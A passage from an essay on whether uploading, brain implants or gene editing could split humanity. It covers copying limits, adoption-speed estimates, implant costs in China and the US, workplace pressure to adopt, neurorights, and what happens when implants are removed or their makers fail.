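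*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* also discusses beings that could each benefit more from resources than any human. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse such beings with large populations whose claims are greater only in total. The distinction is useful here because copying produces large populations, which rules about numbers could deal with. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that an upload might have to share her one vote with her copies, or put up enough money to support each copy before making it. They argue that such rules need not discriminate against uploads, since societies would presumably adopt similar ones if humans could have a baby every few minutes.

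In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. If the economy had grown a millionfold, the human share would be a hundred times everything the world produces today. It would be difficult to make a much larger and faster population of digital minds keep to the agreement.

### Could anyone limit copying?

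A national ban could prevent some of this, at least for a time. Replacing a profession with copies would take huge amounts of hardware, and the copies would have to find employers, so a secret operation could hardly do it. But even a small secret operation could be horrific. Hanson warns that a thief who stole one copy of an upload could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves.

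Competition from other countries could undermine one country's rules. Hanson expected that if one country banned uploading, another would eventually develop it. By then computers would be cheaper, so the first uploads could run faster and make more copies before anyone else caught up. Bostrom preferred to tax the kinds of mind he feared and subsidise the kinds people value, but he thought a country doing this alone would fall behind less scrupulous rivals. He thought only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, could control the process permanently. It might be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers or a dictatorship.

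How urgently the world would need a treaty depends on how much uploads would speed up economic growth, which is disputed. If one country's economy doubled every month while its neighbour's stood still, it would grow 64-fold relative to the neighbour's in six months, and hardly any treaty could be negotiated in that time. If uploads raised the country's growth from 3% to 6% a year, which Caplan would already find amazing, and its neighbour kept growing at 3%, its economy would take about 24 years to double relative to the neighbour's, which is long enough for ordinary diplomacy.

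Shulman thought that superorganisms might make a singleton easier to create. Two rival states could send joint teams of inspectors into each other's territory, then return the inspectors to a saved state so that they took no secrets home. But a government could also use copies to watch all its citizens, and Shulman acknowledged that this could produce a permanent tyranny.

### How uploads might divide among themselves

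Uploads might split into several groups rather than form a single one separate from the rest of humanity. Hanson expects them to trust their own clans more than people today trust their families, and he expects large clans to discriminate against small ones. Uploads who remembered life as humans might also feel distant from those who did not.

Speed would also divide uploads. Hanson expects them to settle into a few common speeds, each about eight times faster than the next slowest, because people who work together need to run at the same rate. An hour for a slower upload would be a full working day for a faster one. Cities might separate into districts by speed, and faster uploads would have higher status. Editing minds could create deeper differences. Two copies of the same woman might have little in common if one had rented out half her faculties or removed her interest in art and sex.

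In 1994 Hanson argued that groups who live and work together rarely fight. Short people do not rise up against tall people, partly because they have close friends who are tall. Divisions of clan and speed among uploads would similarly be less dangerous if every clan had members at every speed than if one clan supplied all the fast managers and another all the slow workers.

Some of these divisions might even make uploads and humans allies. A retired upload could make her savings last by running slowly, perhaps at human speed. She would then depend on investments and laws that much faster minds controlled, so she would have good reason to side with unmodified humans against those faster minds.

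## Would a technological split open faster than a genetic one?

A technological split could open sooner than a genetic one, mainly because an adult can start using a device at once, whereas an edited embryo takes about twenty years to become a working adult. Otherwise, devices might not spread any faster than edited genes. The cochlear implant, the most successful device connected to the nervous system, took almost forty years from its first US approval to reach a million users.

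### When each technology might work

How long a technology takes to develop is separate from how fast a gap grows once the technology works. None of the three is ready. He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, produced the first babies with edited DNA in 2018, but he was trying to protect them from HIV. Schaefer (2019), in *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement*, calls the process relatively crude. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's Child*, writes that genetic enhancement is well beyond current technology, mostly because scientists know too little about which genes produce the traits parents would want.

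Brain interfaces do not yet give healthy people much beyond what a screen and a microphone can. Uploading is clearly the furthest off, since nobody has faithfully emulated even a worm. It is harder to say whether genes or implants will enhance people first, because both depend on discoveries that nobody has made. Embryo selection might matter before gene editing does, but it can change less, because parents can choose only among the embryos they have.

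### Reaching 1% of humanity

We can compare how fast the three technologies would spread by assuming that they all work and estimating how long each would take to reach 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people.

Suppose parents genetically modify 1% of the roughly 130 million children born each year. That adds 1.3 million modified people a year, so reaching 80 million would take about 62 years, ignoring deaths.

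For implants, start from Neuralink's 30 or so participants and suppose that the number of users doubles every year. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(80,000,000 / 30) ≈ 21.3

so implants would take about 21 years.

For uploads, start from a single mind. Copying it would take little time, so the spread would depend on how fast people built computers to run the copies. From one upload to 80 million, the hardware would have to double about 26 times:

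log₂(80,000,000) ≈ 26.3

Eighty million copies of one person would be an enormous workforce, but at most one person would have left the biological population. For 80 million different people to upload, technicians would have to scan 80 million brains. This would also take 26 years if the total number of scans started at one and doubled every year, but it would require a huge industry of microscopes as well as computers.

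The results change a great deal with the assumptions. The last column of the table allows twenty years for edited children to grow up.

| Route | Assumption | Years to reach 80 million | Years until all 80 million are adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | 1% of births | 62 | 82 |
| Genes | 10% of births | 6 | 26 |
| Genes | Total starts at 30 and doubles every year | 21 | 41 |
| Implants | Users double every six months | 11 | 11 |
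| Implants | Users double every year | 21 | 21 |
| Implants | Users double every five years | 107 | 107 |
| Uploads | Hardware doubles every year | 26 | 26 |
| Uploads | Hardware doubles every two years | 53 | 53 |

The growth rate matters most. If 10% of parents modified their children instead of 1%, genetic modification would reach 80 million people in about six years, well before implants whose users doubled every year. The starting number matters much less. Starting with 300 Neuralink users today instead of 30 would save only about three years. Uploads could gain more from a larger starting number, because the computers might already exist. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one human emulation might fit on 4,500 to 9,000 AI chips, so a company with a million chips could run at least 110 copies from the first day and skip almost seven of the 26 doublings.

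Comparing a fixed share of births with a number that keeps doubling is also a little unfair. If 1% of babies were edited each year, edited people could never make up much more than 1% of the population, unless the count included children who inherit the changes, whereas doubling would cover everybody within a few more years. If the total number of edited people also started at 30 and doubled every year, it would reach 80 million as soon as implants would, but half of those people would be less than a year old. The twenty years of childhood are the only delay that would remain however popular gene editing became.

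### How fast earlier implants spread

The number of people with Neuralink implants grew fastest at the start, and its latest doubling took a little under a year. The Debrief's *Neuralink Set to Launch 'High-Volume' Brain Implant Production as Competitors Weigh In* (2026) reports that the company implanted its first patient in January 2024 and had reached 12 by September 2025. It had more than 30 by November 2026, according to Silverman. But it is much easier to go from 12 patients to 30 than from 12 million to 30 million. If the number kept doubling every year, surgeons would have to operate on 40 million people in the year before it reached 80 million, or about 110,000 a day.

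Elon Musk hopes to automate the surgery almost entirely and promised "high-volume" production for 2026. Carolina Aguilar, who runs the rival company INBRAIN, told The Debrief that she took this to mean hundreds of implants a year, rising towards the low thousands.

Cochlear implants have been on the market long enough to show how use of an implant grows after the first few patients. US regulators approved the first one in 1984, and nearly 100,000 people had one by September 2006, according to NIH's *Cochlear Implants*. AIP's *Peering into the past and future of cochlear implants* (2022) puts the number of users at over a million by July 2022, which means it doubled about every five years. At that pace, brain implants would take more than a century to go from 30 users to 80 million.

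Growth was probably faster in the early years. Even if only 30 people had a cochlear implant in 1984, the number must have doubled about every 1.9 years to reach 100,000 by 2006. A brain implant that followed the cochlear implant's path after approval would have 100,000 users after 22 years, a million after 38 and 80 million after about 70. That is slightly slower than the genetic route with 1% of births.

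Cochlear implants have spread slowly even among the people they are meant for. *Trends in Adult Cochlear Implant Access and Uptake* (D'Haese, Van de Heyning and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only 2.5% of profoundly deaf people worldwide had one in 2019, and no more than 20% in most rich countries. The estimates are rough, and D'Haese works for a manufacturer, which has an interest in pointing out unmet need. Still, if a device that restores hearing spreads this slowly, we can hardly count on one that makes a healthy person somewhat better at her job to spread faster, even though anyone might want it.

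D'Haese and colleagues also cite a study of six developed countries in which fewer than 10% of eligible adults had an implant, while uptake among children approached 100% in some countries. Parents have a special reason to act early, because deaf children learn to speak more easily if they can hear from a very young age. Even so, parents seem far more willing to choose an operation for a deaf child than deaf adults are for themselves. Parents would also make the choice about genetic enhancement, so it might attract customers more easily than a brain implant for adults.

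Deep brain stimulators have spread even more slowly. They treat Parkinson's disease and other disorders by sending electrical pulses deep into the brain, and US regulators first approved them in 1997. In the *Proceedings of the Eighth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, specialists estimated that surgeons had implanted 208,000 worldwide by 2020. The proceedings of the 11th meeting put the figure at 263,000 in 2023, and those of the 13th at no fewer than 300,000 in September 2025. The total grew by about 18,000 a year in both periods, with no sign of regular doubling. Jha, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* that only 1 to 2% of eligible US patients get the treatment each year, despite good evidence that it works and insurance that covers it. They expect brain interfaces to spread gradually too.

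Development has also been slow. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023) describes BrainGate, then the largest and longest trial of an implanted interface, which gave implants to 14 people between 2004 and 2021. The first US pivotal trial of such a device, Neuralink's LINK, came 22 years after BrainGate's first participant, and even LINK is for patients. An enhancement for healthy people would need its own evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks of surgery.

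All these comparisons are with devices that need surgery. A headband that worked as well as an implant could spread much faster, because factories could make millions of them and no surgeons would be needed to fit them. A technological split that opened within a few years would probably have to start with a device that doesn't need surgery.

### Yesterday's children

If gene editing improved quickly, edited people would not form a single group. In *Yesterday's Child*, Sparrow argues that each year's children would soon be out of date. Large improvements require editing the early embryo, so each person gets one chance, with whatever edits are available at the time. Children conceived in 2035 would have better enhancements than those conceived in 2030. Employers would compete for the newest group for a few years and then prefer the next. People with older edits would find fewer jobs and earn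 less, and society might come to rank people by when they were enhanced.

In the example with 1% of births, the 80 million edited people would range from newborns to people in their sixties. If the technology had improved every year, the oldest might have more in common with unmodified people than with the youngest. The genetic split would then look more like a series of small differences than a gap between two groups.

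Sparrow assumes rapid progress only for the sake of argument, because people who want enhancement soon have to assume it too. Schaefer thinks the assumption is wrong. Thousands of genetic interactions influence intelligence, so a large improvement would require many edits at once, and scientists would not know whether these had worked until the child grew up. They could hardly show within five or ten years that a newer set of edits was better. Schaefer expects small, well-tested changes, with differences between generations too slight to create new social classes. This is a strong reply to Sparrow, but it also means that genes would take a long time to produce any large gap.

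The philosopher Julian Savulescu would be less troubled if enhancements did become obsolete. In *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, he points out that computers, phones and education also improve quickly, and asks why genes should be special. He writes that he would be furious if regulators had denied him eighty extra years of healthy life because people born later could get even more. Sparrow answers that people can retrain when their skills go out of date but cannot replace the edits they were born with. Sparrow is right about that difference, but it does not show that an outdated enhancement is worse than none. Parents who agree with Savulescu would still edit their children, so obsolescence alone might not slow the spread of editing much.

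Devices could avoid the problem if someone who got an interface at thirty could get a better one at forty. In an earlier paper, *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015), Sparrow doubts that this would always be possible. Surgery can remove tissue or leave scars that make the next implant harder to fit. He imagines a USB port in the back of the neck whose installation damages the nerves needed for a newer kind of connector. Many people might also be able to afford the latest implant only once.

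Replacing electrodes requires more surgery, which is already a practical problem. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026) note in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* that an upgrade may mean further surgery, removing the implant, or leaving the old hardware switched off inside the body. Software is much easier to replace, and an update can improve an implant's decoder overnight.

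Better software can improve a cochlear implant, but the electrodes limit the gains. In *Celebrating the one millionth cochlear implant* (2022), Fan-Gang Zeng reports that improved sound processing has helped users understand speech in noisy places. In quiet, however, average scores for people with one implant have stayed about the same since the early 1990s, at 70 to 80% of sentences recognised. The electrodes sit too far from the auditory nerve to convey subtle changes in pitch. A person with a brain implant might likewise get frequent small upgrades but wait decades for a large one.

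Sparrow also suggests that some implants may work well only if the brain learns to use them early in life, which would remove the main advantage of devices. Audiologists advise giving cochlear implants to children born deaf as soon as possible, because young brains adapt more easily to the signals. If an implant that wrote new information into the brain needed similar early training, surgeons would have to put it into small children, and the gap would take about twenty years to reach the workplace, as it would with genes. Adults have learned to use implants that read from the motor cortex, so this concern applies mainly to devices that write to the brain.

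### What faster research would shorten

AI could shorten development considerably. Jha and colleagues attribute the slow progress of brain interfaces to unstable signals, wires through the skin, limited power and immature decoders, which are all engineering problems that AI could help solve. AI could also help scientists find out which genes matter by searching the DNA and life histories of people who are already adults. Uploading might speed up the most, because it has the longest development ahead and uploads would not have to grow up.

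But the same progress would make it harder to keep up with AI. *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, another reply to Sparrow, doubts that enhancement would keep people competitive with machines, partly because enhancement technologies are not yet improving quickly.

Research can't make children grow up faster, which slows the science of gene editing as well as its spread. If researchers wait to see how one set of edits turns out before designing the next, they can complete about three rounds in sixty years. A company that released a new implant every three years would release twenty in that time. Better predictions could let gene editors begin the next round sooner, but parents would then be relying on a forecast of how their own child would turn out.

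Safety testing of implants is somewhere in between. The 14 people in BrainGate had their implants for an average of 872 days, or 12,203 days in total. A trial with a thousand volunteers would collect as many days in less than two weeks. It would be much better at finding rare complications of the operation, but it couldn't show what happens in the third year.

Some problems take even longer to appear. Xing and colleagues describe a woman in Utrecht who used an implant at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of those years it was her only way to start a conversation. Her use declined after about the sixth year, and she stopped at seven and a half because she could no longer control it reliably, although nobody found a technical fault. A two-year study would have missed this, and LINK will follow its participants for 24 months after implantation, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink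 gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026).

AI might detect some slow damage early. In a study of 980 electrodes removed from three people, the electrical resistance of one type of electrode tracked several kinds of wear. A program that learned such patterns could predict a failure years in advance. But the relationship did not hold equally for all materials, and checking the predictions would still take several years.

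Research would do less to speed the spread of a device that already worked. Jha and colleagues blame the low use of deep brain stimulation on fear of the operation, benefits that take time to appear and unequal access to treatment. Surgical robots could ease the shortage of specialists, but patients would still have to agree to the surgery. A government that feared falling behind might offer implants before long-term results were available. The gap would then open years earlier, and any harm that took five years to appear would be discovered only after many people had the device.

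## Who could cross over, and would children inherit the difference?

Almost any adult could in principle get a brain implant, and every child of an implanted parent would be born without one. A technological split therefore looks much more open than a genetic one. But if implants were expensive and useful enough, they could run in families about as strongly as edited genes, because families pass on money as well as genes.

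### What children would get from their parents

Suppose 80% of people whose mother has an implant get one themselves, compared with 20% of everyone else. The difference of 60 percentage points measures how strongly implants run in families. If the same rates hold in the next generation, a woman with an implant will see 68% of her daughters' children get one, compared with 32% for a woman without an implant. The difference shrinks to 36 points, which is 60% of the original difference.

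Edited genes fade similarly if descendants keep having children with unmodified partners. Incomes offer a rough guide to how strong the link between parents and children might be for implants. The economist Miles Corak estimated in 2013 that American parents who earn 10% more than others have children who earn about 4.7% more. In Denmark the figure was about 1.5%.

| Share of the original difference that remains | Children | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren |
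|---|---|---|---|
| Edited genes, with unmodified partners | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| Implants, in the example above | 60% | 36% | 22% |
| Implants, if they follow American incomes | 47% | 22% | 10% |
| Implants, if they follow Danish incomes | 15% | 2% | 0.3% |

So a device that nobody inherits could still set families apart for as long as edited genes do. Edited families could keep their whole advantage by marrying one another, which would change the first row completely. But parents everywhere pass half their genes to each child, whereas a government could use subsidies, better schools or taxes to weaken the link between generations for implants.

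The money earned with an implant could outlast the implant. A lawyer whose interface doubled her output might save an extra $100,000 a year for 20 years. At a 5% return, those savings would grow to about $3.3 million. Her son would inherit the money even if he never had an implant, and even if implants had become free by then.

Adults would also be unable to cross over if the device worked well only in people who got it as small children, which is possible for implants that write information into the brain. A woman whose parents refused it when she was three could not get the same benefit at thirty, at any price. Her parents would have made the choice for her, much as they would have with her genes.

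Uploads are different because a copy of an upload starts with all of the original's skills and memories. An upload's biological children would inherit neither unless someone scanned them and edited their minds. They might not inherit the upload's money either, since an upload need not die. If the lawyer uploaded herself and left her $3.3 million invested at 5%, she would have about $435 million after a century, and an inheritance tax would never apply.

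### What an implant costs, and who may have one

China is the first country to put an implanted interface on sale. Its regulator approved NEO, made by the Shanghai company Neuracle, on 13 March 2026, and a Shanghai hospital carried out the first commercial operation on 13 July (王, 2026, *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*). NEO's electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain. When a paralysed person tries to grasp something, the system detects the attempt and an air-powered glove closes the hand.

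The system costs about 400,000 yuan (roughly $57,000), and patients still pay more than 300,000 yuan of that themselves, according to 张 (2026), *40万元临床应用！华山医院完成上市植入式脑机接口手部运动功能代偿系统首方*. The patient's share is over seven years of the average Chinese person's disposable income in 2024. The operation is a tiny part of the bill. Sixth Tone reported that implanting a device in Wuhan, the first such operation charged under China's new national pricing scheme, cost 6,552 yuan ($925), which research funds covered.

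China's basic public insurance can cover the surgeon's fee but leaves patients to pay more than 300,000 yuan for the electrodes, chips and other parts, according to 中金在线's *商业健康险投出创新药械“信任票* (2026). Yicai Global's *Shanghai Hospital Performs World’s First Commercial BCI Implant Surgery Using Homegrown Device* reports that Shanghai residents can buy a supplementary policy that pays 30% of the cost of eligible parts, up to 150,000 yuan a year. On parts costing 300,000 yuan it would pay 90,000, which roughly fits the bill that 张 described. 金 (2026) reported in *脑机接口首张处方在上海开出，全球首例植入手术成功完成* that the city's health insurance officials are still working on how to pay for implants.

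Neuracle had sold only 13 of its brain-computer interface systems by late September, and surgeons had implanted eight of them, according to the company prospectus as summarised in *手握脑机接口“全球首证”冲上市，博睿康距离盈利还有多远？* (周, 2026). Neuracle also had more than 70 provisional orders.

Medical rules exclude far more people than price does. 虎嗅网's *全球首例获批植入式脑机接口NEO完成商业化手术，面向脊髓损伤患者* (2026) reports that NEO patients must be between 18 and 65 and unable to grasp because of a spinal cord injury in the neck. Their condition must have been stable for six months, and the part of the brain that controls movement must still work. After surgery, they need six hours of training a day for at least a month. China has more than 3.7 million people with spinal cord injuries, but only some of them meet these conditions. Studies of other devices are selective too. A Beijing clinic had seen over 1,600 people interested in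 brain interfaces by the end of 2025, and only about 10% qualified for a study, according to 在人间's *脑机接口进医保，医院门诊挤满了想试一试的人* (2026).

However rich they are, healthy people therefore cannot buy NEO for its approved use, which is to help people with paralysis. But healthy people could get implants without any new law on enhancement. In the United States, doctors may use an approved device for purposes its regulator never assessed, so once an implant is on sale there, a willing surgeon could put it in a healthy person. Some developers also see no firm line between treatment and enhancement. Sumner Norman of Merge Labs told Core Memory that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum", and that devices which restore lost functions will eventually create new ones.

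Outside China, insurers have little to cover yet. *How Much Does Neuralink Cost in 2026?* (Hale, 2026) reports that Neuralink has not set a price and that participants in its trials pay nothing. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the company expected each operation to cost it about $10,500 and planned to charge insurers around $40,000. American insurance might pay for a patient's implant, but Medicare, the public scheme for older and disabled people, can generally pay only for what is reasonable and necessary to treat illness or injury. A healthy buyer would have to pay the full price.

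She might borrow the money. A loan of $57,000 at 6% over ten years costs about $7,600 a year, so anyone whose implant raised her pay by clearly more than that would gain financially. A lawyer's pay could easily rise that much, but a cleaner's probably could not, because faster communication with an AI would not help him clean more rooms. An expensive implant would then divide people by occupation as well as by wealth, and exclude almost everyone in poor countries.

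### A gap that a company could change overnight

An implant's usefulness depends on its software and on the AI it connects to, and the company that supplies them can change both remotely. In 2017 Tesla temporarily unlocked extra battery capacity to give drivers fleeing Hurricane Irma in Florida more range. Its software had blocked that capacity because the cars' owners had paid for smaller batteries.

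An implant company could do the same with its decoder. Suppose ten million people have the same implant and the company starts charging $500 a month for the version that makes them faster at work. If three million keep paying, the other seven million lose most of their advantage overnight, though the hardware in their heads hasn't changed. The company could also narrow the gap by giving everyone the best version or by releasing its AI to people who use a screen, whereas nobody can adjust the effects of edited genes this way.

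Herbert Sim, whose company Neurochip develops wearable interfaces, thinks even a safe, affordable headset might keep its most useful features behind a subscription, according to The Next Web's *Brain-computer interfaces could create a new digital divide*. He has a product to promote, but ordinary software already works this way. Customers could switch to a rival headset quite easily, but someone with an implant would need another operation, so her supplier could raise the price a lot before she left.

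### How many people would want one

In November 2021 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 10,260 American adults about computer chip implants in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, 56% thought it would be bad and 31% were unsure. 20% said they would definitely or probably want an implant themselves, and 78% said they would not.

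Pew had asked a similar question in 2016, about a device that would make healthy people much better at concentrating and processing information, and 32% wanted one while 66% did not. The wording changed between the surveys, so the apparent fall in interest may not be real. In the 2016 survey, 73% expected brain chips to increase inequality because only the wealthy would be able to get them at first.

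The 2021 survey also asked about editing a baby's genes to greatly reduce the risk of serious disease. Among respondents, 48% said they would want this for their own baby and 49% said they would not. This fits the higher uptake of cochlear implants among children than among adults, but it doesn't prove that people prefer editing genes to implanting chips, because preventing disease is easier to support than enhancement.

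If four in five people really would refuse an implant, most of humanity would stay unmodified even if implants were free, and the split would follow people's attitudes as well as their incomes. But answers about a hypothetical product are weak evidence of what people will do once their colleagues have it. Pew's respondents answered before Neuralink had implanted anyone and before ChatGPT existed. More than half also said they would find brain chips more acceptable if users could turn the effects on and off, or if no surgery were needed, and an effective headband would meet both conditions.

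### Pressure to join

In the same survey, 60% thought that people would feel pressure to get an implant if many others had one. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz explain how this could happen in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017). For most of history, the rich could buy better education and health care but not a much better brain. If they could, Korinek and Stiglitz argue, the wealthiest people might become many times more productive than everyone else. Rich people would have a strong incentive to buy each enhancement to keep other rich people from overtaking them, especially in markets where the best performer takes most of the reward.

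Everyone else would have to rely on technology that had become cheap or free. If that technology always lagged ten years behind the best, faster innovation would widen the gap, because more progress would happen in those ten years. This is probably the best argument that falling prices would not be enough to prevent a split between the two groups. Its weakness is that it assumes money can buy a large improvement, which no implant yet offers a healthy person.

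Competition could also push people into buying implants that leave them no better off. If one of two lawyers competing for the same clients gets an implant and wins most of the work, the other may get one too. They then share the clients as before, but both have had brain surgery and owe $57,000. Their clients may get better or cheaper advice, but a lawyer who gave up her implant alone would lose work to the other.

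Dean Ball was thinking of this kind of competition when he wrote on Hyperdimensional that he worried most about whether people would be free not to merge. He wants them to be able to refuse for medical, family, religious or other personal reasons. But he thinks markets work like evolution, and that people who merge will probably outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so". Ball is generally sceptical of regulation and wants governments to let people decide how they merge. Even so, he expects some government intervention to be necessary to protect those who refuse.

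Lesaja and Palmer (2020), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Dangers of Neurocapitalism*, make a similar point about technology that people already use. In theory anyone can do without email or GPS, but doing so takes great effort and puts people at a disadvantage, so they accept whatever terms the companies set. Lesaja and Palmer expect brain interfaces to spread much as smartphones did. The comparison works better for a headband than for an implant, because most people will put up with a lot of inconvenience to avoid brain surgery.

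Employers might be able to get workers to adopt interfaces without ordering them to, by paying for the devices, promoting people who accepted, and setting targets that others found hard to meet. Safety is another reason employers could give. Some companies already sell headbands that monitor heavy-machinery operators' brain activity for signs of fatigue, and a mine could reasonably insist that its truck drivers wear them. Once drivers wore them every day, the mine could more easily introduce a version that did more.

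Armies have more power over their members than employers do. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded six teams to develop interfaces that able-bodied soldiers could use without surgery, possibly to control groups of drones. A 2021 report by the British and German defence ministries suggested that national interest, rather than ethical argument, might decide whether countries used human augmentation.

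Soldiers can have a formal right to refuse an enhancement and still be under pressure to accept it. US Air Force pilots on long missions could decline amphetamines without punishment, but under the consent form, a commander could then declare them unfit to fly the mission. A soldier who refused a brain-computer interface could likewise lose the work he had trained for.

### Rules on access and refusal

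UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It calls on governments to keep neurotechnology affordable and inclusive, and to require explicit consent and transparency. It advises against non-medical use in children and young people, whose brains are still developing, and warns against employers using the technology to monitor productivity.

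The advice on children would help keep the boundary open, because parents could not give their children a head start that nobody could match as an adult. But if a device worked only in people who got it young, following the advice would mean giving up the enhancement, and a country that ignored the advice would have the only enhanced workers.

No government has to follow any of this, because a UNESCO recommendation is not a treaty. Member states' main duties are to put it before their own authorities and report on what they have done. The United States, where Neuralink and Merge Labs are based, has announced that it will leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

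Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, and his colleagues have campaigned for five "neurorights", including a right to fair access to mental augmentation. Under this right, governments would have to regulate enhancement according to a principle of justice and guarantee all citizens equal access. The proposal has no legal force unless a country puts it into law.

Equal access would also be extremely expensive if it meant giving everyone an implant. At NEO's price, devices for 260 million American adults would cost about $15 trillion, roughly half of what the US economy produces in a year. Even a much cheaper implant would compete with treatments for the sick for money and surgeons. A government could promise equal access more cheaply by subsidising headbands, or by banning enhancements until most people could afford them. A ban would be hard to maintain if other countries sold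 enhancements.

Some lawyers object to neurorights altogether. Jan Christoph Bublitz argued in *Novel Neurorights: From Nonsense to Substance* (2022) that the proposals are poorly defined, treat brain technology as more exceptional than it is, and risk devaluing human rights by adding too many new ones. He would rather develop existing rights such as freedom of thought. His objection is convincing for privacy and consent, which existing rights partly cover, but less so for access to enhancement, because no established human right clearly entitles a healthy person to a better memory.

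Chile has gone furthest in making such ideas binding. A 2021 constitutional amendment requires scientific and technological development to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires lawmakers to protect brain activity and the information from it. In 2023 the Supreme Court relied on the amendment when it ordered Emotiv, an American company, to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator's headset.

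The amendment would give Chileans good grounds to resist a compulsory implant, but it does not entitle them to one they want. In 2022 the physician and ethicist Joseph Fins criticised the reform as vague and too focused on protecting people from technology. He thought it might make it harder to help patients with brain injuries who need that technology.

The simplest protection for people who refuse is a ban on compulsion. In 2006, Wisconsin passed a law that forbids requiring anyone to have a microchip implanted. In an essay, the technology analyst R. Ray Wang (2026) argues for a broader right to be "purely human without mods".

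Such laws stop employers from requiring implants, but they cannot make a lawyer without one as productive as a rival who has one. Laws could also forbid employers to ask about implants, as US law has largely forbidden them to ask about genes since 2008. But employers could still favour the more productive lawyer by measuring how much work each one does. Protecting people who refuse implants would therefore probably mean reserving some work for them or supporting their incomes. Korinek and Stiglitz argue more generally that taxes could compensate people who lose from new technology, if governments are able and willing to collect them.

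## Can a person or a population go back?

Someone with a brain implant can usually stop using it or have it removed, but she may not get her old life back. An upload could not return to a brain that was cut up for scanning, and a person with edited genes cannot reverse the edits. A family can go back over generations, because children are born without implants and may not inherit their ancestors' edits.

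| Can they go back? | Implant | Upload, if the scan destroyed the brain | Edited genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Usually, but often at a high cost | No | No |
| Family line | Yes, since children start without one | Copies stay uploads; children born earlier stay human | Yes, over several generations |
| Population | Yes, but work may depend on the devices | Only through people who never uploaded, or new babies | The gap can close, but the edits remain in circulation |

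### Taking an implant out

A person who stops using an implant can leave it switched off in her head or have another operation to remove some or all of it. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* (van Stuijvenberg, Bassil and colleagues, 2026) describes lasting drawbacks to both. Hardware that stays in place can rule out MRI scans and some other treatments, which she is more likely to need as she gets older. Removal can leave scar tissue that may make her ineligible for a later implant, even if she had the first one taken out to get a better one.

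It is hard to say how often removing an implant does lasting harm. The review *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* reports that few data exist from retrieved devices, and that implant studies are small and sometimes count the same patients twice.

The brain also changes while an implant is in it. Users learn to produce activity that the decoder can read, and an implant that wrote signals into the brain might lead it to rely on them. Some of these changes can help. ECOticias' *Six years after paralysis, brain implants restored movement and touch* (2026) describes Keith Thomas, a paralysed man whose implants helped him grasp a cup and drink, and who kept some of his gains when the implants stopped. But a healthy person who let an implant take over a skill for ten years might lose that skill. Surgery could remove the device, but she would have to relearn what it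 had done for her.

### The woman who missed her device

Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, lost an implant that she had come to regard as part of herself. Kenneally (2021) tells her story in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* In November 2010, a surgeon in Melbourne laid a silicone strip with 16 electrodes across the surface of her brain and ran wires under her skin to a unit in her chest. She was one of 15 patients in the first human trial of a device from NeuroVista, a Seattle company.

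The device was meant to predict seizures. For the first couple of months, the patients' recordings were so strange that the researchers almost gave up before they realised that the brain was reacting to the surgery. Once the system had recorded about half a dozen of Leggett's seizures, the researchers could tune an algorithm to her brain. A handheld unit then flashed a red light about 15 minutes before a seizure, so she had time to take medication, and she stopped having seizures. She said that she and the device "became one", and she had a self she could trust for the first time.

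NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, after spending $70 million. Leggett's doctors let her keep the implant as long as they could, but the company would not be able to help if the battery ran out, a wire broke or the wound became infected. Accounts differ on how much choice the patients had. Kenneally calls the removal inevitable, while jmason.ie (2024), a blog quoting *MIT Technology Review*, says participants "were advised" to have their implants removed. Nobody offered Leggett counselling afterwards. When Kenneally asked her about the device six years later, she began to cry and said, "I miss my device."

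Frederic Gilbert, a philosopher at the University of Tasmania, interviewed Leggett and concluded that she and the device had together formed a new person. If he is right, removing the device did more than end a treatment. But it was also one of the few things that had ever controlled her epilepsy, and anyone would grieve for a treatment that good. Her interviews are not enough to tell which loss caused her grief, and the answer matters for enhancement. A healthy person who gave up an implant would have no illness to return to, so she would suffer much less than Leggett did, unless she too had come to feel that the device was part of her.

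Hannah Galvin, another patient in the trial, hated her implant. Its warning light flashed constantly because it was correctly predicting as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She became depressed and was enormously relieved when surgeons removed the device, but she still knew about the seizures.

Gilbert, Cook and O'Brien interviewed six of the patients. Some felt more in control of themselves, while others felt distress and a break in their identity. Six people are too few to show which reaction is more common.

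### When the company stops supporting it

More than 350 blind people had an Argus II, a retinal implant that gave them a crude form of artificial vision. Its maker, Second Sight, began phasing it out in 2019, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*. In March 2020 the company announced that it was laying off 80 of its 108 employees, and it stopped offering upgrades, although its website had promised them. Users could keep a device that would soon be obsolete or have invasive surgery to remove it, according to Healthcare Packaging's *Second Sight Leaves Patients with Obsolete Implants*.

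An implant can fail without warning. Science Friday reports that Barbara Campbell was changing trains in the New York subway when the implant that had let her see patches of light and dark for four years beeped and shut down. Boing Boing's *Bionic eye company going out of business* (2022) points out that once Second Sight had withdrawn its support, a single broken wire could permanently end a user's artificial vision. Sandberg, in *Your eyes will be discontinued*, compares this to "bricking", when a smart gadget stops working altogether because its maker no longer supports it.

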